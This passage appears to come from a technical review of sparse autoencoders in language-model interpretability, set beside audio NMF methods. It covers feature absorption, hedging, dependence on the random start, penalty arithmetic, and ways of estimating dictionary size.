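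Each letter had one atom, or at most a few, that stood out clearly. But none of the SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did. In the sparsest SAEs, a letter's atoms were seldom active on words starting with other letters, but they were also inactive on many words starting with that letter. In SAEs with more active atoms per token, the atoms were active on more of the words starting with their letter, but also on more words starting with other letters.

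One atom in the third layer seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. An atom that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

Two further measurements showed that the "short" atom carried the missing information about the letter. It was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main atom was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they set any other atom to zero. When they removed the S direction from the atom and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. They named this fault feature absorption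 because the specific atom had absorbed part of the general one.

A small artificial example reproduced the effect. It used data made from four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions, and an SAE with exactly four atoms. When the features occurred independently, each atom matched one feature. In a second version, the second feature occurred only when the first was present, as "short" occurs only with an initial S. The first atom then became inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second atom pointed along the sum of the two features. Because the dictionary had the right number of atoms in both cases, the cause was the sparsity penalty rather than dictionary size. The penalty is lower when one active atom represents both features.

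Audio researchers have no established name for this fault, but it closely resembles the version of the two-note passage in which an atom for the whole chord leaves the low-note atom inactive. "Starts with S" corresponds to the low note and "short" to the high one. Plain NMF fits the passage equally well with an atom for each note, so the gap in the low-note atom's activity appears only if the random start happens to lead there, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty favours such gaps.

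Absorption is another reason not to name an atom after its strongest examples alone. The S atom's strongest examples all begin with S, and no one will notice the S words it misses without searching for them. Someone who used an atom with similar gaps to detect deception could miss a whole category of deceptive text.

Chanin and colleagues measured the rate of absorption among words the probe classified correctly. They counted a word as a case of absorption if every atom for that letter was inactive and one other atom, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

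They believe the true rate is higher, because their count leaves out cases where several atoms share the absorbed direction or where the general atom is only weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. But spelling may be an unusually severe test. Every word determines its first letter, so any atom for a particular word could absorb that letter, and few other properties of text form such a strict hierarchy.

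### Mixed atoms in narrow dictionaries

Absorption grows with width, but narrow SAEs have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. The paper found that when a dictionary has too few atoms and the features are correlated, each atom blends in parts of features that have no atom of their own.

Their simplest test used two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single atom:

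- If the features occurred independently, the atom matched the more frequent one exactly, and the decoder's constant term took up the average of the other.
- If the second feature occurred only with the first, in a fifth of its appearances, the atom tilted toward the second. Its similarity to the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the first.
- If the second feature tended to occur without the first, the atom tilted away from it and contained a negative amount of it.

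This blending comes from the squared reconstruction error, which can be lower when an SAE rebuilds both features imperfectly than when it rebuilds one perfectly and ignores the other. Bricken and colleagues had shown that the loss used to train language models encourages this kind of mixing in the models' own neurons, but they expected squared error to prevent it in SAEs. A stronger L1 penalty removed the blend when the features were only mildly correlated, because the blended atom was active too often. It did not help with the strict hierarchy or with features that tend not to occur together.

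This is the best match between the two fields, because minimizing reconstruction error also blended the two notes when the two-note passage had only one atom. The negative blend has no counterpart in NMF because NMF atoms can't contain negative numbers.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real models by enlarging an SAE's dictionary. If an old atom contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own atom. They added 64 atoms to a trained SAE and continued training it, and also trained the original for the same additional time. Then they measured how far the old atoms had moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

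On Gemma 2 2B they tried widths from 128 to 65,536. The score was much higher at 4,096 atoms and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. The score is an indirect measure, because it counts movement toward a new atom as well as away from it and does not check what any atom represents. But one example fits the explanation well. When they added a single atom to a dictionary of 8,192, the new atom came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old atom that changed most along the new atom's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

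Together, the two studies imply that changing an SAE's width cannot fix both faults, because narrower SAEs have more hedging and wider ones have more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside a large one to reduce absorption, face the same trade-off because their small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. The experiments stopped at about 65,000 atoms, so they don't show whether hedging becomes negligible in the dictionaries with millions of atoms that companies have trained.

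### Different atoms from different random starts

Changes in the atoms are evidence about dictionary size only if they are larger than the changes a new random start would cause. For this reason, Févotte and Idier had to check their six-atom fits of the piano recording by hand. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the effect of the random start in SAEs. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on the same layer of Pythia 160M, another small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights.

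An algorithm then paired each atom with one in the other dictionary to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same pairing, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the atoms met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

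Some of the unmatched atoms were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its nearest atom in the other dictionary had a similarity of just 0.1, so an atom can be easy to describe and still depend on the random start.

The figures above come from TopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty in their GPT-2 SAEs, and 94% of the atoms had a close match in another SAE of the same size. The differences they found between sizes are therefore unlikely to be due to random initialization.

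Newer measurements are more encouraging for TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms on GPT-2. They called an atom stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About half of the atoms were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. With an L1 penalty and a similar number of active atoms, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

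They also varied the dictionary size for TopK SAEs. Each cell below gives the unstable share followed by the stable share.

| Model and layer | 16,384 atoms | 32,768 atoms | 65,536 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22%, 34% | 16%, 36% | 9%, 39% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6%, 51% | 10%, 57% | 47%, 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5%, 68% | 0.8%, 63% | 2%, 51% |

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows. The table shows the same trend for Gemma but not for GPT-2. Almost half of the Pythia atoms became unstable at the largest size. The two studies recorded different parts of the models and used different rules for a match, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the table is a reason not to assume that any one trend with width holds everywhere.

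The unstable atoms contributed little. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable atoms, the reconstruction and the model's predictions worsened much more than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable atoms mentioned fragments of words, as in "words starting with El", far more often than descriptions of stable atoms did.

As a group, however, the unstable atoms occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and much the same dimensions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region and divide it differently. To check that this can happen, they made artificial 32-dimensional data from 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Separate runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an atom for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

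The two-note passage has a small version of the same ambiguity when the high note never sounds alone. The low note and the high note span the same plane as the low note and the chord, so which pair NMF finds depends on its random start. In both fields, a group of atoms can be reproducible even though the individual atoms are not.

Nobody appears to have published comparable tests on the latest large models. The largest model in these comparisons of random starts is Llama 3 8B, released in 2024. The 2026 study used GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 2B.

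### A search for known features

These studies of real models have no list of true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used artificial data to test when an SAE recovers a known dictionary and when it merges related features. He followed a published plan with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of at most about eight features. In some pairs, one feature occurred only with the other, as in the first-letter task.

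The plan covers 165 settings, combining eleven proportions of nested pairs, five strengths of the L1 penalty, and dictionaries of 128, 256 or 512 atoms. Plascencia ran ten of these with 20 random starts each, for 200 fits in total. He counted a dictionary as recovered if every feature had its own atom with a similarity of at least 0.95. A merge was an atom that was almost entirely a blend of two features, like the "short" atom that also contained the S direction.

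He found no recoveries and no merges, even though the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Across all fits with 256 atoms and the one setting with 512, only 0.4% of features had a matching atom. The typical feature's best match had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 atoms, with the other settings fixed, raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. It also produced the only splits, in 5 of the 20 runs.

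Plascencia checked two simple explanations. Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing. He also ran all 165 settings with the usual way of training SAEs, on small random batches instead of the full data set, and again found no recoveries or merges in 3,300 fits. (A third of those fits used 128 atoms, which is too few to recover 256 features.)

Too many active atoms may explain what went wrong. On average, between 75 and 123 atoms were active for each data point, at least ten times the true number and more than the 64 dimensions of the data. With that many active atoms, a dictionary can reconstruct almost anything without matching the features. Smaragdis and Venkataramani's network had a similar fault before they added a sparsity penalty.

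SAEs for language models usually work in a very different range. The GPT-2 dictionaries used for stitching had about 40 active atoms for hidden vectors of 768 dimensions. So Plascencia's result doesn't show that those SAEs miss their models' features, and the absence of merges doesn't contradict the absorption found in Gemma. He also used only one random set of features and one type of SAE. His nested features were rarer than the others, so he could not separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

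The experiment shows that small examples provide limited evidence. The SAE that exactly recovered four independent features had 50 dimensions to hold them, so the features did not overlap. With four times as many features as dimensions, the same basic type of SAE found almost none of them, and this failure did not show in its reconstruction error.

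## What a sparsity penalty charges for, worked in numbers

In the artificial example with four features, the SAE had the right number of atoms but still absorbed one feature into another, because that lowered its sparsity penalty. The calculations in the table show which kinds of splitting a penalty discourages and which it encourages. They compare three penalties, calculated separately for each input: the sum of the squared activations (energy), the sum of the activations (L1) and the number of active atoms (L0). The examples are made up and don't come from a published paper. In every row, both descriptions reconstruct the input exactly and all atoms have length one, so only the penalties differ.

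| Change in the description | Energy | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom becomes two identical copies | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| One note becomes two atoms with separate frequencies | 5 → 5 | 2.24 → 3 | 1 → 2 |
| A general atom and a detail atom become one specialised atom | 1.25 → 1.25 | 1.5 → 1.12 | 2 → 1 |
| A parent atom and a child atom become one joint atom | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1.41 | 2 → 1 |

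### Copies and fragments

Two identical atoms at 0.5 rebuild a sound as well as one atom at 1, but their energy is only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With n equal copies, the energy is 1/n. An energy penalty therefore encourages copies, an L0 penalty discourages them, and an L1 penalty does neither.

This contradicts Smaragdis and Brown's 2003 reasoning that spreading a note over many rows of H would add energy, which they gave when they added a term for the overall size of H to their loss. Their term is the square root of the energy, and it also falls from 1 to 0.71 when two copies replace one atom.

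Spreading a note exactly over several non-negative atoms of length one can't raise the sum of the squared activations. The energy of the rebuilt sound equals that sum plus an extra amount for every pair of active atoms that share frequencies, and the extra amounts can't be negative because the spectra contain no negative numbers. The sum is therefore never more than the energy of the sound, which is the value a single matching atom gives. The second row of the table shows the limiting case. It splits the low note (2, 0, 1, 0) into an atom for 200 Hz and an atom for 400 Hz, which share no frequencies, so the sum stays at 5.

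Smaragdis and Brown observed that the term turned surplus atoms into faint noise. The calculation is evidence against their explanation, at least for atoms of fixed length, but not against the observation itself. (Their formula leaves the length free, so rescaling alone could shrink the term.) Their argument works better with L1, the plain sum of the activations, which is used in the Patrik Hoyer term they compared theirs to. Splitting the note by frequency raises L1 from 2.24 to 3. Replacing a single atom with near-copies also raises L1 slightly. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9, rebuilding a sound halfway between them takes an L1 of 1.03, compared with 1 for a single atom that matches the sound.

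None of the three penalties changes if an atom is split into duplicates that are active at different times. If one copy is active in the first half of a recording and the other in the second half, every moment has the same activation as with a single atom, so all three totals are the same. To remove such a duplicate, the loss has to penalize each atom across the whole data set.

### Details that depend on context

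The third row concerns a general feature that occurs in two contexts, such as the word "the" in algebra and in topology. The two inputs are g + 0.5a and g + 0.5b, and they are equally common. Here g, a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times L1. For simplicity, the activations stay at the values they would have without the penalty.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Squared error | L1 | Loss |
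|---|---|---|---|---|
| g alone | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| One atom along g + 0.25a + 0.25b | 1 | 0.125 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
| g, a and b | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| One specialised atom for each input | 2 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.11 |

The two specialised atoms have the lowest loss, even though the dictionary with three atoms separates the general part from the details. Letting the activations shrink to their best values would lower each loss by 0.0025 per active atom without changing the order. The second row shows hedging, because the best single atom contains a little of both details.

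Retuning the penalty would not reverse the order of the last two rows. For a detail of size d, the specialised atom has an L1 of √(1 + d²), while the general atom and the detail atom together have 1 + d, which is always more. At this penalty weight, the specialised pair also has a lower loss than g alone for any d above zero. The difference is 0.24 when d is 0.5 and about 0.01 when d is 0.1, so even when contexts differ only slightly, an extra atom reduces the loss if the dictionary has room for it.

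A narrow dictionary often has no atoms to spare. Giving every combination its own atom takes more atoms than describing the parts separately, as with Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes. This fits the finding that features split as dictionaries grow, but it doesn't settle whether the language model itself represents the parts or only the combinations.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, used the same reasoning to argue that L1 favours common combinations of features. He added that these combinations can crowd out rare features. In his example, an SAE has three atoms for two common features and one rare one. It may use the atoms for one common feature alone, the other alone, and both together, leaving none for the rare feature.

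The loss from the context example gives a rough idea of when this would happen. If the features are perpendicular and of size 1, a joint atom lowers the loss by 0.1 × (2 − 1.41) = 0.059 each time the two common features occur together. When the rare feature occurs without an atom of its own, the loss is 1 instead of 0.1. The exchange therefore lowers the average loss if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature. A fourth atom would solve the problem here, but Till expected that if the two common features occurred in varying proportions, the SAE might use its additional atoms for those proportions instead.

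In reply to Till, one reader asked how the encoder could keep the joint atom inactive when only one of its two features is present. Another answered that the atom can add the two features and subtract 1, which gives 1 for the pair and 0 for either feature alone. A third had trained a small SAE on artificial data with perpendicular features, and it had not learned any of them separately.

Another commenter agreed that, with unlimited atoms and data, an SAE could achieve perfect reconstruction and sparsity by splitting features as far as possible, which would discard all the structure in the data. But they thought that in practice too much splitting might be better than too little, since researchers can still trace a model's computations through the pieces. Till answered that this would not help with rare features that have no atom at all.

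He proposed adding a penalty for atoms that point in similar directions. When a commenter quickly tested such a penalty on a one-layer model, it lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 with about the same number of active atoms. The commenter did not check whether the atoms matched the model's features any better.

### A child feature that implies its parent

The last row of the first table shows absorption. A parent feature, such as "starts with S", and a child feature, such as "short", are both present and have perpendicular directions. The faithful description uses one atom for each, so its L1 is 2. The absorbed description uses a single atom that points along their sum, with activation √2, so its L1 is about 1.41. When the parent occurs without the child, both dictionaries use the parent atom with activation 1.

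The limit on active atoms in TopK SAEs can have the same effect as an L1 penalty. If only one atom may be active, the faithful dictionary must omit either the parent or the child, with a squared error of 1, while the joint atom leaves no error. If two may be active, the joint atom has no advantage in this example, though it would leave room for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B as well as in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

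They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. The proof introduces a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The child atom's decoder vector is the child direction plus δ times the parent direction. The parent atom's encoder subtracts δ times the child, so when both features are present, the parent atom has activation 1 − δ and the child atom has activation 1. Together they supply

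(1 − δ) parent + (child + δ parent) = parent + child,

which is exact for every δ. If both features occur together with probability p₁₁ and the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ grows. In the four-feature example, the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, so the average for these two atoms drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

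The proof allows the child atom to grow longer than one, which overstates the saving for an SAE with decoder vectors of fixed length. With the length fixed, L1 when both features are present is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This falls from 2 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and to 1.41 at δ = 1, and average L1 drops from 0.30 to 0.27, so the conclusion still holds.

Both atoms are active until δ reaches 1, when L0 drops from 2 to 1. A small step toward absorption therefore lowers L1 but not L0, although full absorption lowers both.

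The proof covers one family of solutions for two perpendicular features of constant size. It doesn't show that full absorption is the best of all possible dictionaries, or that training will find it. To see what happens under less tidy conditions, Chanin and colleagues ran two more artificial experiments:

- They let the size of the parent feature vary. When both features had size 1, the parent atom stayed active at 0.22, and the child atom was active at 1.27. When the parent's size fell to 0.75, its atom became inactive.
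- They let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent atom was active at 0.67 and the child atom at 1.05.

They call this partial absorption. A joint atom fixes the proportion of parent to child, so the SAE uses the parent atom to correct the difference. When both features have size 1, the L1 totals are 1.49 and 1.72, still below the faithful description's total of 2. Some absorption can therefore occur without a strict hierarchy.

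### Conditions for a stable dictionary

The calculations so far compare a few dictionaries chosen by hand. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever process generated the data. The setting is sparse coding with non-negative activations, an L1 penalty and atoms of length one. There is no encoder, so the activations are always optimal.

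One condition relates the angle between two atoms to the inputs on which they are inactive. If it fails, some small change to the activations would lower the loss. To test the first atom against the second, we take each input on which the first is inactive, divide the second atom's activation by its average over all inputs, and subtract 1. The range from the smallest to the largest result must include the negative of the atoms' cosine similarity. With more atoms, the range becomes a region with one dimension per atom.

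In Chanin and colleagues' four-feature example, a faithful hierarchy fails the condition. The child is absent whenever the parent is absent, so the only result is 0 − 1 = −1. The condition would hold only if the two atoms had a cosine similarity of 1, making them identical, but the faithful atoms are perpendicular.

After absorption, the parent atom is inactive when neither feature is present and when both are. The child atom is active in 5% of inputs, so the results are −1 when it is inactive and 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 when it is active. The cosine similarity between the parent atom and the joint atom is 0.71, and −0.71 is between −1 and 19, so the absorbed pair passes.

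Dorrell concludes that splitting and absorption are two ways of reaching the same kind of stable dictionary, in which no two atoms of a family are active together. Splitting replaces "dog" with a separate atom for each breed. Absorption does the same, except that one of the atoms covers every dog whose breed has no atom of its own. A related condition is that if "labrador" has no atom and occurs only with "dog", an optimal "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction, which is another case of hedging.

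Another result gives a test for whether adding an atom could lower the loss. If the penalty weight is 2λ, the existing dictionary is sufficient only if it rebuilds every input to within a distance of λ. In the example with two contexts, the weight was 0.1, so the limit is 0.05. When the atoms in use are perpendicular, the penalty shrinks each one's optimal activation by 0.05. An input rebuilt from a single specialised atom therefore has an error of exactly 0.05, which is within the limit (ignoring the decoder's constant term). An input rebuilt from the general atom and the detail atom has an error of 0.05 in each of two perpendicular directions, or about 0.07 in total, so a new atom that combines them would lower the loss.

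The same logic applies to every input that needs two atoms at once. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, a dictionary with one atom per data point is among the best possible. Data points that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant can share an atom, and points very close to the constant need none. Nothing in the loss would stop features from splitting before that point, so a researcher can't expect splitting to end once the dictionary has as many atoms as the model has features.

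Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of atoms in an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active atoms, he found no violations on the type of web text used in training. He did find violations when he applied the SAE to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, or to computer code. On French text, an atom for French loan words was active every time a certain grammatical atom was, which made them parent and child. SAE atoms therefore appear not to form hierarchies on the SAE's own training data, as the theory predicts. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet it and still be far from optimal. Meeting it also doesn't show that the atoms match the model's features.

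### When one parent atom is cheaper than its children

In the calculations above, the specialised atoms always had the lower penalty because only one context or child was present at a time. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider inputs that contain several children of the same parent, and work out when a single parent atom has a lower penalty than separate child atoms. They call the replacement of the child atoms by the parent atom absorption, which is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by the word. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task, a child atom takes over part of the parent atom's role. In audio terms, absorption as *HiPACE* defines it is a form of merging.

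Their model gives each child the direction v + αr, where v is the parent direction, r is a detail that belongs to that child alone, and α is the size of the detail. The details are perpendicular to v and to one another. If k children are present, the input is their sum, and the loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active atoms. Two dictionaries compete:

- With an atom for each child, the reconstruction is exact and k atoms are active, so the loss is λk.
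- With only the parent atom, one atom is active and all the details are lost, so the loss is α²k + λ.

The parent atom has the lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children, 0.375 for three, and close to 0.25 for many. For one child there is no threshold, because using the parent atom loses the detail without reducing the penalty. The example with two contexts is this one-child case, with g as the parent and α = 0.5, so no L0 penalty, however strong, would give the general atom a lower loss than the specialised ones.

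The formula compares only these two dictionaries. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also consider a third, which has a parent atom and separate atoms for some of the details. This mixed dictionary never beats both of the others at the same penalty weight, yet trained SAEs sometimes contain this mixture.

A test on artificial data covered 30 combinations of family size and detail size. In every case, the parent atom began to give the lower loss at a penalty weight within about 5% of the predicted one. However, the test calculated the two dictionaries' losses directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs, which used a TopK limit instead of the penalty, came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 cases.

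The evidence from a language model is weaker. The paper tested an SAE for Pythia 160M on families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Its preregistered prediction was that families with a higher threshold would be less likely to share one dominant atom, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, which the paper traces to differences in family size.

They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the dictionary matches the parent direction and the child directions. They settled its definition before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce these values. But the threshold estimate uses family size in place of the number of children present at once, and the correlations control for family size. This leaves mainly the size of the details, so the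 result may show only that families with more distinct members have a weaker match to the parent direction, which would be expected under many theories.

### The lowest loss and the result of training

Absorption could also arise without a sparsity term in the loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs that minimize only reconstruction error and obtain sparsity from the encoder's function, as in TopK. It proves that if an encoder can give each family of concepts its own atom, another encoder can move one member of a family to a separate atom while the rest stay on the family's atom. It connects such patterns to partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't lower the loss, so training may get stuck.

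This suggests a different cause from the one in Chanin and colleagues' proof. Better training should produce more absorption if absorption lowers the loss, but less if training is stuck at a partial minimum. The theorem shows only that an encoder can produce the pattern, not how often training ends there. The analysis also approximates the loss by treating features as so rare that they almost never occur together.

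Plascencia gives the clearest warning against predicting what an SAE will learn from its loss. He cites a proof from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda that, for two nested features, the best sparse-coding dictionary has one atom for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, which is the absorbed dictionary from the calculation. But none of the SAEs he trained on 256 features contained such a joint atom, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

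The penalty did affect how closely his SAEs' atoms matched the features. With half of the pairs nested, raising its weight from 0.0001 to 0.003 increased the typical feature's best match from a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73. At a weight of 0.01, the similarity fell to 0.58, and more atoms were active than before, each more weakly. A stronger L1 penalty can thus leave more atoms active, even though it penalizes their total activation.

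Plascencia's results may depend on the type of SAE. In a test by Tang and colleagues with 1,000 artificial features in 768 dimensions, a ReLU SAE recovered none to a similarity of 0.95, while a TopK SAE recovered 85%. Plascencia's features were much more crowded, with four for every dimension, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. He lists the encoder, the number of features, the limited data and the course of training as possible reasons why his SAEs differed from the two-feature optimum, but his experiments don't separate their effects.

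## Estimating the number of atoms from the data

A penalty calculated separately for each input cannot remove a duplicate atom that replaces the original partway through a recording. Several audio methods therefore penalize each atom's use over the whole recording. The user starts with more atoms than the recording should need, and the fitting process shrinks the surplus ones to zero. The number of atoms left is the estimate of K. Researchers have also tried to estimate dictionary size for SAEs, mostly with other methods.

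### One relevance weight per atom

Tan and Févotte pruned the four-note piano recording from 18 atoms to six with automatic relevance determination, a technique from Bayesian statistics. Each atom k has one relevance weight λₖ, which sets the expected size of both its spectrum (a column of W) and its activations (a row of H). The fit minimizes

(reconstruction error)/φ + Σₖ [(uₖ + b)/λₖ + c log λₖ].

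Here uₖ is the atom's total use. In the L1 version, it is the sum of all entries in the atom's spectrum and activations, and in the L2 version it is half the sum of their squares. φ is the assumed noise level, and a and b are parameters of the prior on the weights. The constant c grows with the data. For F frequencies and N moments, it is F + N + a + 1 in the L1 version and (F + N)/2 + a + 1 in the L2 version.

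The program repeats three steps:

1. It updates H with the usual multiplicative rule, but adds a term to the denominator that grows as λₖ shrinks.
2. It updates W in the same way.
3. It sets each λₖ to (uₖ + b)/c.

A little-used atom gets a small weight, which enlarges the denominator in its next update and shrinks the atom further. An atom needed to fit the data has a large numerator, so it keeps its size. The weight of a surplus atom falls to its minimum, b/c, where its spectrum and activations are both zero. The effective dictionary size is the number of atoms whose final weights exceed this minimum by more than a small tolerance.

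Substituting the best λₖ into the loss turns the penalty into c times the sum of log(uₖ + b), plus a constant. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the penalty is smaller when use is concentrated in one atom than when it is spread over several. Suppose b = 1 and a note needs a total use of 100. If one atom has all the use, the sum is log 101 = 4.62, and a second, unused atom adds log 1 = 0. If two atoms have a use of 50 each, the sum is 2 log 51 = 7.86.

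In the L2 version, two identical copies divide the use in exactly this way. In the L1 version, their penalty is even higher, at 8.55, because the entries of the two spectra add up to more than those of one. If one copy covers the first half of the recording and the other the second half, the penalty is 8.55 in both versions, assuming the note is equally active in each half. The penalty therefore acts on the kind of duplicate that per-input penalties miss.

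A split survives if it improves the fit enough. For the piano recording, c is about 600, so with the uses in this example, a second copy would have to lower the error by about 1,950 to survive. That averages 0.0056 per cell over the spectrogram's 346,000 cells, which is roughly the Itakura-Saito error of a reconstruction that is 10% too low.

### How far the count depends on the settings

Tan and Févotte tested the method on the swimmer data, 256 artificial images of a fixed torso with four limbs. Each limb takes one of four positions, so the true dictionary has 16 parts. Starting from 32 atoms, the L1 version found 16 for every value of a up to 500. The L2 version gave different counts from different random starts. When a was 750 or more, its 16 surplus atoms remained because they fit noise.

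In the piano test, the relevance (measured above the floor) fell by a factor of about 2,000 between the sixth and seventh atoms, so the cut-off was easy to place. The result hardly changed with a, but runs from some random starts failed to separate the notes. The run with the lowest loss out of ten always succeeded.

A test on share prices shows that the best number of atoms also depends on the task. Tan and Févotte hid half of the entries in a table of daily prices for 30 companies and predicted them from the rest. The L2 version kept almost all of its 25 atoms, yet it predicted the hidden prices better than plain NMF did at any K. The L1 version pruned more atoms and predicted less well. A penalty can therefore improve prediction even when it removes few atoms.

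### Joint and marginal likelihood

Standard criteria for choosing a model's size, such as the Bayesian information criterion, add a penalty for each parameter. Tan and Févotte point out that these criteria assume the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grows. In NMF, the number grows with the data because each new frame of audio adds K activations, one for each atom.

In *Nonnegative dictionary learning in the exponential noise model*, Dikmen and Févotte (2011) score the dictionary alone. Ordinary NMF maximizes the joint likelihood by finding the dictionary and activations that together make the data most probable. Dikmen and Févotte instead maximize the marginal likelihood, which averages the probability of the data over all possible activations, weighted by their prior probability.

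A made-up example shows why a spare atom affects the two scores differently. A sound has one frequency and four moments, with powers of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3. An existing atom already reconstructs a power of 1 at every moment. A spare atom can add either 0 or 2, with equal probability. A power x with reconstruction y has likelihood (1/y) exp(−x/y) under the noise model that corresponds to the Itakura-Saito measure.

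| Dictionary and score | Moment with power 0.5 | Moment with power 3 | All four moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare atom | 0.607 | 0.050 | 0.0111 |
| Spare atom, best activation at each moment | 0.607 | 0.123 | 0.0274 |
| Spare atom, average over its activations | 0.444 | 0.086 | 0.0076 |

When the score uses the best activations, the spare atom raises it at the loud moment and leaves it unchanged at the three quiet ones, because the fit can set the atom's activation to zero there. When the score averages over activations, the atom lowers the score at the quiet moments by more than it raises the score at the loud one. The marginal score is therefore higher if the atom's spectrum is zero.

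Dikmen and Févotte added noise to the swimmer data, which has 16 true parts, and fitted it with dictionaries of up to K = 20 atoms. The joint likelihood kept rising past K = 16, and maximizing it at K = 20 produced spurious and duplicated parts. The marginal likelihood levelled off at K = 16. Maximizing it at K = 20 recovered the true parts, and the extra atoms went to zero. The marginal likelihood is too hard to compute exactly, so their method maximizes an approximate lower bound on it.

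On the four-note piano recording with K = 20, 12 atoms went to zero. Of the other eight, three were inaudible and five were significant, one for each note and one for the transients. Tan and Févotte's six atoms also included one for the release of the pedal, so the two methods differ by one atom on this recording even though both seem to work.

The method pruned far less on a commercial recording. Dikmen and Févotte started with 50 atoms for the first 40 seconds of "God Only Knows" by the Beach Boys. Only five went to zero and seven more were inaudible, which left 38. One of the remaining atoms represented the opening chord, and another represented the cymbal. There is no list of true parts to compare with the 38, so the full arrangement may need that many fixed spectra, or the method may have kept fragments of notes.

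### Priors for an unlimited number of atoms

*Bayesian Nonparametric Matrix Factorization for Recorded Music* (Hoffman, Blei and Cook, 2010) proposes a related method, gamma-process NMF, which gives each atom a gain that multiplies its spectrum and activations. The prior on the gains is a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is inversely proportional to the starting number of atoms, so starting with more atoms makes each one less likely to be loud. With the prior's other settings at 1, about six gains on average exceed 0.001 under the prior, whether the model starts with a hundred atoms or a million. More atoms can remain active after fitting if they improve the fit to the data enough.

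On artificial data made from nine atoms, the program started with 50 atoms and kept nine. The smallest gain among those nine was 0.06, and the largest among the other 41 was about 0.00000002. On music, it started with 100 atoms and kept 50 for "Funky Kingston" by Toots and the Maytals, 53 for a clip of Beethoven's "Kreutzer" Sonata, and 38 for Nick Drake's "Pink Moon".

To check these counts, Hoffman and colleagues fitted a version without gains at many fixed values of K and calculated a bound on the marginal likelihood for each. The automatic counts were close to the best fixed values. The method was also fast, because the program stopped updating atoms once their gains became negligible. For "Pink Moon", it took 645 seconds, compared with 857 seconds for a single fit with 100 atoms and no gains.

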